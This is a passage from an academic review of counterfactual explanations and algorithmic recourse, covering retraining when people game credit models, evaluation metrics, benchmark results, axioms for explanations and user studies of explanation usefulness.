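In a small example, half the applicants have a feature value of 1 and half have 3, and their true scores equal these values, so the best weight is 1. With c(a) = a² and κ = 1, everyone raises the feature by half the weight. If this is real improvement, true scores rise by the same amount and the weight stays at 1. If it is gaming, the weight falls to 0.83 after one refit, then rises to 0.85 and settles there, close to the optimal weight of 0.847. With κ = 10, the weight under gaming goes from 1 to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.42 over the first three refits, and it takes much longer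 to settle.

The main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining gets close to a stable model, with high probability and enough data:

κ < γ / (βΛ).

Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly its gradient can change. Λ grows when actions are easy to take and when they have large effects on the features or the true score. A second theorem shows that the stable model is then close to the optimal one, with a gap proportional to κΛ/γ.

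The condition doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement. A large effect on the true score makes the condition harder to meet, although real improvement left the weight unchanged in the example. The theorem also doesn't imply that people improve, because a model can be stable while everyone games it.

The experiments used records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan and simulated loan data with seven features. The theorem covers only values of κ up to about 0.00000001 on these data, but retraining often settled when κ was far higher. It settled within a few rounds at every value tried on the Taiwan data, but failed to settle on the loan data when κ was 5, 10 or 15. A slower version, which adjusts the weights a little each round, kept making progress on both datasets. The stable models also had lower losses than a model that ignored people's responses, and the difference grew with κ.

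Avasarala and colleagues say that their approach reduces incentives to game, but their experiments don't measure gaming. The results show which features people act on, and this mostly follows the assumed costs. There was also little opportunity for gaming, because every feature people can change in the loan data affects the true score, directly or through another feature, and the "true" score in the Taiwan data is itself a prediction calculated from the features. The model treats higher scores as better, but both scores, as described, seem to be reversed, since larger loans raise the first and the second is a probability of default.

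The model is also limited because the recommended action depends on the weights but not on the person, so everyone's features shift by the same amount. A lender with a squared loss, as in the experiments, could correct for this by subtracting a constant from every score. In the small example, that would restore perfect predictions with a weight of 1. Subtracting a constant wouldn't work for real recourse, which goes only to people who were refused, and they need different amounts of change. The theorem doesn't cover this more important case.

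### The applicant's side

Most of this work assumes that the bank's refusals are roughly right, but 10 of the 100 refused applicants in the earlier table would have repaid. Suppose our applicant is one of them, and her balance is low only because she paid for her mother's operation. She doesn't need to become a better borrower, and a year of extra saving would penalize her for the bank's mistake. If she borrows $5,000 from her brother for a week, the bank makes the right decision. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task.

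It is hard to blame her for doing this, but the bank can't sensibly recommend it, because the same trick works for the 90 who would default. Once enough people use it, the bank will raise the threshold or stop giving weight to savings, and the next person it wrongly refuses will find it harder to get a loan.

It would help her more to be able to contest the decision, for example by showing the bank the hospital bill and her record of paying rent on time. To do that, she needs to know that her balance counted against her, whether or not changing it would make her a safer borrower. Advice limited to improvements could leave this out, just as Kenji's advice left out his race, so König and colleagues suggest giving people who want to contest a decision a more varied set of explanations. A bank can therefore recommend only real improvements, but its explanations should also cover other factors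 that affected the decision.

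## How these explanations are evaluated

Researchers mostly judge counterfactual explanations by measures that a program can compute immediately, because they rarely have records showing whether the advice worked. A loan applicant, for example, finds out whether the bank's advice worked when she applies again, perhaps a year later. A smaller number of studies ask people to rate the explanations or use them.

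### The computed measures

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Validity | Answers that reach the target ÷ cases explained |
| Proximity | Average change per numerical feature, in standard deviations |
| Sparsity | Features changed ÷ all features |
| Plausibility | log p(x′), where p is an estimate of how common such cases are |
| Diversity | Average distance between pairs of answers for the same person |
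| Cost | Sum of the costs of the actions |
| Run time | Median seconds per answer, with any training time given separately |
| Gain in return | Return of the new run − return of the recorded run |
| Changed actions | Number of steps at which the two runs differ |
| Reachability | Number of actions needed to get to the new state |

The last three are for sequential decisions. The formulas for validity, proximity and sparsity come from *FlowCF* (2026), which counts changed numbers and changed categories separately. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark, measures plausibility with a density model. If the target is a number, *CEL* replaces validity with the average gap between prediction and target, so an explanation that puts an applicant five points above the target scores the same as one that puts them five points below.

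Papers also use the same names for different quantities. Lower proximity is better in *FlowCF*, but in tests of RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic define proximity as 1 minus the distance, so higher is better.

### Scoring two answers for the applicant

The applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank, and needs her salary plus five times her balance to reach $225,000. One answer is $5,000 more in the bank. Another is $10,000 more salary and $3,000 more in the bank. Suppose the bank's customers earn $75,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and save 30% of their salary plus an amount that varies from person to person with a standard deviation of $2,500. Balances then have a standard deviation of $6,500.

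| Measure | $5,000 more in the bank | $10,000 more salary, $3,000 more in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Yes |
| Proximity (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood, relative to the most typical customer | −4.5 | −0.6 |

The first answer is closer to the original profile and changes fewer features, but the second is more plausible because few people who earn $75,000 have $30,000 in the bank. Under these assumptions, profiles like the second are about 48 times as common as profiles like the first.

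To choose between them, a program might add proximity and sparsity, subtract w times the log-likelihood, where w is a weight, and pick the answer with the lower total. With w = 1, the second answer has the lower total, 2.1 compared with 5.4 for the first. With w = 0.1, the first has the lower total, 1.33 compared with 1.54. The ranking changes at about w = 0.15, and the bank's data provide no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

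Laugel and colleagues point out that such criteria often have no common scale, and that many methods rank them by priority instead. The choice of ranking still matters, because the program selects the first answer if sparsity comes first, and the second if it starts by discarding every profile with a log-likelihood below −2.

The sparsity score is also a little unfair to the second answer. If a $10,000 rise brings $3,000 of extra savings, the score counts two changed features, even though she takes only one action.

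For sequences, the usual trade-off is between the gain and the number of changes. For the doctor's patient who stayed ill on two low doses, changing one dose gains an expected 0.86 good weeks, and changing two gains 1.10. The second change is worthwhile only if the penalty for each change is below 0.24.

### Averages that hide failures

A program that returned the applicant's profile unchanged would get perfect scores for proximity and sparsity, but it would not change the decision. Many papers therefore average these measures over valid answers only. A method can then score well by failing on the hard cases, because the average leaves them out.

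Suppose ten applicants need $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000 more in the bank. One method finds the smallest change for all ten, which averages $5,500. Another finds changes for only the two easiest cases, and its changes are twice as large as needed, at $2,000 and $4,000. Its average over those two is $3,000, so it looks better although it is worse for every applicant.

*Multi-SpaCE* (2025), which deals with data recorded over time, reports that the rival method Glacier had a good proximity score of 0.42 on a set of heart recordings, but 83% of its answers were invalid. Comparing methods only on the cases they all solve would be fairer, as long as the paper also reports how many cases each method failed.

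Even when two methods have similar validity, which one does better depends on the measure. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) compares its own method with one called M-CELS on another set of heart recordings. The new method was valid in every case and M-CELS in 97%. M-CELS changed the recordings about a sixth as much, but its counterfactuals scored lower on an outlier detector (0.879 against 1.000). On a different dataset, the new method was again always valid but M-CELS was valid in only 23% of cases, so its smaller changes there mean very little.

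### What benchmarks find

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets. Its own method, DANCE, produced the most plausible counterfactuals. More diversity generally came with less plausibility, especially where features are strongly related. For example, if salary and savings rise together, fewer combinations of the two are realistic. *PAR* (2026) also reports that more plausible counterfactuals often have to be further from the original case.

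In the 140-dataset comparison, methods that changed few features also tended to make small changes. Laugel and colleagues say that these two goals, sparsity and closeness, often conflict. Both can be true, because a poor method may change too many features by too much, so good methods beat it on both measures. Once a method has removed the unnecessary changes, it can improve on one measure only by doing worse on the other.

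*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared four methods for explaining sequential decisions, using a simulated bike-sharing system. The agent moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages, and each explanation is a state in which the agent would have made a different move. One method is based on *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which trains a neural network to turn one state into another. The other three are versions of RACCER.

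| Method | Training | Time per explanation | Plausible | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under a millisecond | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | None | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER, evolutionary search forward | None | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER, evolutionary search from an earlier state | None | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

Training a network and using it to generate explanations takes less total computing time than the fastest search after roughly 1,500 explanations. But almost a fifth of the network's answers broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold.

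All four methods found an answer for 99% of the 100 states tested. That is much higher than RACCER's 75% in the dragon game, probably because any different move counted as success here, while the dragon game required a specific one. Coverage figures are difficult to compare unless the targets are equally hard to reach.

A method may also perform worse than its own paper reports. *Recourse Bench* (2026) collects 27 recourse methods, sorts them into four tiers by what code and other materials are available, and checks whether each method's main published claims can be reproduced. This is probably more useful than another ranking of methods, although a reproducible claim can still rest on a poor measure.

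### Properties that cannot hold together

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) examines which properties a method can guarantee for every case and every classifier. Its example is a program that suggests where to take a friend, given the weather and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
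| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

An explanation is a set of feature values that serves as either a necessary or a sufficient reason. A necessary reason consists of values the case already has and whose loss would change the decision, such as hot weather when the decision is to go to the beach. A sufficient reason consists of values whose presence would change the decision. For a friend who likes reading on a freezing day, hot weather is a sufficient reason against going to the cinema.

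Amgoud and Cooper state nine properties, or axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values the case has |
| Coreness | It contains only values that every case with that decision has |
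| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly these values changes the decision, whatever the new values are |
| Novelty | It contains only values the case lacks |
| Strong Validity | Every case with these values gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting these values into this case changes its decision |

"Feasibility" here is unrelated to whether a person can make the change. The first theorem is that no method can satisfy all the axioms in any one of these seven sets.

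| Incompatible axioms | Why |
|---|---|
| Success, Non-Triviality, Coreness | The two mountain cases have no value in common |
| Success, Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | For reading on a freezing day, whichever values one replaces, some replacement still leads to the cinema |
| Success, Novelty, Strong Validity | If the decision depends on whether two yes-or-no features match, no new value guarantees a different one |
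| Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility, Novelty | The case would have to both have and lack the same values |
| Success, Feasibility, Weak Validity | Putting a case's own values back changes nothing |
| Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Feasibility | All cases with the same decision would need a value in common |
| Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence, Novelty | Cases with the same decision may between them have every possible value, which leaves no new one |

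All seven sets include Success, so a method that may return nothing can avoid all these conflicts. A second theorem shows that every other combination is possible, except those that include an axiom but omit one it implies, such as Strong Validity without Weak Validity.

Further theorems identify five types of explanation, each with its own set of axioms. Methods that return the nearest case with a different decision, including the one by Wachter and colleagues, all produce the same type, which satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity. Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method with these three properties amounts to ranking the possible answers and returning the top ones. The axioms don't determine whether that ranking should put distance, cost or plausibility first.

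For the loan applicant, an answer of this type is a balance of $30,000, which gets her the loan only if her salary stays at $75,000 or more. Strong Validity requires an answer that works whatever her salary is, so she would need $45,000 in the bank.

Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons would suit people better because they are shorter. For example, "because it is hot" covers every change of weather. But necessary reasons don't work well for numerical features. None of the applicant's features is a necessary reason for her refusal, because a different value isn't always a better one. Her balance could be different by being lower, for example, and she would still be refused.

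The axioms also require only that the decision change, without requiring that it change to the desired one. Suppose a friend is reading on a freezing day and wants to go to the mountain. Hot weather would change the decision, but it would send the friend to the beach, so this explanation doesn't help. When there are more than two possible decisions, an outcome-driven method has to add the requirement that the new decision be the desired one.

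Another result explains why papers report validity more confidently than proximity. For yes-or-no features and a classifier written as a logical formula, a program can quickly check that a counterfactual changes the decision. Checking that no closer counterfactual exists is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast way to do it in general. Researchers therefore usually compare a method's distances with those of other methods, but all of these distances may be far from the smallest possible.

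Amgoud and Cooper note that allowing only changes a person can make may violate Success by leaving some people without an explanation. That result is correct for an applicant who has no way to qualify, so a benchmark shouldn't count it as a failure.

### Whether people like the explanations

User studies measure at least four different things.

| What the study measures | The question for the loan applicant |
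|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does she like the explanation? |
| Prediction | Can she tell what the bank would decide in another case? |
| Choice of action | Does she choose something that would get her the loan? |
| Outcome | Does she get the loan? |

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure. In their loan-officer study, Singh and colleagues compared plain counterfactuals with explanations that name an action. They recruited 70 people online and excluded 16 who didn't seem to engage with the task. They padded the plain counterfactuals so all the explanations were about the same length. Participants ranked the plain counterfactual last 52% of the time.

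Participants' preferences varied with the case, though. When a customer's income was too low, the action-based explanations suggested a promotion, a new job or a second job, and many participants found this condescending or impolite. These participants were also choosing what to say to someone else, and a refused applicant might be less bothered by the tone and care more about whether the advice works.

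Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire for the people who receive explanations. They took 22 candidate questions from tools used in fields such as patient education and security advice, and reduced them to seven. These ask whether the information

1. is clear,
2. helps the person understand the reasons for the decision,
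3. is relevant to their circumstances,
4. is socially appropriate,
5. lets them find and correct misunderstandings about their situation,
6. lets them identify at least one feasible action, and
7. lets them break an action down into steps.

The questionnaire was validated with 165 online participants, split into two groups. One group saw pairs of explanations and picked the more "actionable" one, without being given a definition of the word. The other group rated single explanations with the questionnaire. The cases were loan decisions and predictions that an employee would resign. Each explanation was a typical case from the data, a counterfactual, or a directive explanation, which names specific actions.

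The first group found directive explanations the most actionable and typical cases the least. The questionnaire results also distinguished directive explanations from typical cases, but less so from counterfactuals. Directive explanations scored significantly higher than counterfactuals on only two of the seven questions for loans (reasons and steps) and one for employees (steps). There was no significant difference on whether people could identify a feasible action. Perhaps people who read that they need less debt can work out that they should pay some off.

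This is a reasonable start, but the validation compares one group's impressions with another's. The researchers say that they measured perceived actionability, and that further work is needed to test whether it predicts what people manage to do.

In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations in automated homes and offices. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six scenes in which a device did something unexpected. In one scene, the air conditioning was running, and the causal explanation was that the sun was out and every window was shut. The counterfactual was that the air conditioning would be off if the door had been open for over ten minutes and at least one window were open.

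Neither causal nor counterfactual explanations did better overall. On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94). They rated the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53), but with 17 participants, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something.

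Trapp and colleagues also report a stronger preference for counterfactuals that people could act on. But they describe the air conditioning scene as offering no possible action, although anyone could open a window. Their example of an actionable explanation is that a door would be open if it were not before 8:30 a.m., but in that case people can only wait. The labels may have been mixed up, so this finding needs checking.

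### Predicting the system and choosing an action

RACCER's user study tested participants on both prediction and choice. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. Participants saw two agents play the dragon game, one that avoids heavily penalized actions and one that wants to finish quickly. For each agent, they studied ten situations with counterfactual explanations, then predicted its action in ten new ones without explanations. The 63 people who saw RACCER's explanations predicted correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the study had no group without explanations.

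Participants then chose which agent they would use to save money and which to save time. The RACCER group was correct 53% of the time and the other group 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants had learned enough to predict many individual moves without understanding each agent's goal. The RACCER group still rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete.

The original GANterfactual-RL study found almost the opposite for satisfaction. Its explanations helped people understand the agents' strategies, but people weren't satisfied with them. Again, better understanding didn't help people choose the right agent for a task. So researchers can't reliably infer understanding from satisfaction, or good choices from understanding.

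Gajcin and Dusparic also tested ACTER, which finds earlier actions that would have prevented a failure. They showed non-experts examples of car crashes with explanations, then asked them ten test questions. The explanations didn't help people diagnose the failures or correct them, even though ACTER is meant to help with correction. One likely reason is that people had to follow a sequence of several actions, whereas most earlier studies showed a single state.

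Studies of simpler decisions have mixed results too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) summarises several. In one, people who had seen counterfactuals predicted an app's decisions better than people who had seen causal explanations or no explanation. In another, counterfactuals didn't improve people's knowledge, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. The fact that people follow advice is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good.

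### Reaching a goal in an unfamiliar task

In the experiments closest to the applicant's situation, participants learn how to feed imaginary aliens. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), they made choices over many rounds to discover which plants make a pack of aliens grow. The feedback included counterfactuals showing what would have worked better. Participants had no prior knowledge of alien diets, so any improvement had to come from the experiment.

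People did learn, and they learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones restricted to plausible cases. This is probably because the plausible counterfactuals differed more from what people had chosen, which made it harder to see which plant mattered. Many benchmarks treat plausibility as a benefit, so an explanation can score better on them while being less helpful. The result may not carry over to loans, where people know what is realistic and would notice an absurd suggestion.

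By contrast, counterfactuals didn't improve performance in some earlier studies. According to the paper, a concrete goal and repeated attempts may explain the difference.

*For Better or Worse* (2023), a follow-up with 161 people, gave participants counterfactuals that showed how to get a better result, what would have been worse, or a mixture of the two. Another group got no explanation. Those who saw only how to get a better result did significantly better than those who got other counterfactuals. The mixture also seemed to help more than seeing only worse results or nothing. This is fairly direct evidence for explanations that start from a desired outcome, at least in a game where people can try again within seconds and mistakes have no consequences.

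### Methods that mark their own work

Many evaluations use the same distance, model or simulator that the method used to find its answers. For example, Gajcin and Dusparic compare RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on the three scores that RACCER minimises. This heavily favours RACCER, because GANterfactual-RL doesn't work with actions. They looked within 20 actions of the original state for each state that GANterfactual-RL produced, and gave the worst possible score to any they didn't find. Their comparison of user predictions is more informative, because neither method optimised for those.

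*PAR* groups feature values into ranges before it searches, and it tests the validity and plausibility of its own explanations with models trained on those ranges. It tests competing methods with models trained on the original values, so the tests differ slightly between methods. *FlowCF* avoids this problem by computing every measure on the original features for all methods.

In the simulated tests by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, some methods recommended actions that worked according to the methods' own fitted models but mostly failed under the true equations of the simulation.

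Both teams could discover this because they had simulated the data. A simulator offers the same advantage for sequential decisions if the search hasn't already used it. The three versions of RACCER scored 100% for plausibility in the bike-sharing test partly because they can only visit states that the simulator produces. A harder test would be to search in one simulator and replay the resulting actions in another, built by different people from different data. This would expose advice that depends on an error in the first simulator, unless the second has the same error.

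Only follow-up data can show what happens when people act on the advice in their own lives, and none of the user studies described here collected it. Even good records of second applications would be hard to interpret, since people who follow advice may be more determined or have more money than those who don't.

A lender could measure the effect of advice by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive a plain counterfactual, specific actions, or the usual letter. It would then compare outcomes for everyone in each group, including those who ignored the advice. If 20% of refused applicants normally get a loan within a year and advice raises this to 25%, the lender would need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also record what people did and whether they repaid, because approvals could rise if applicants gamed the lender's criteria.
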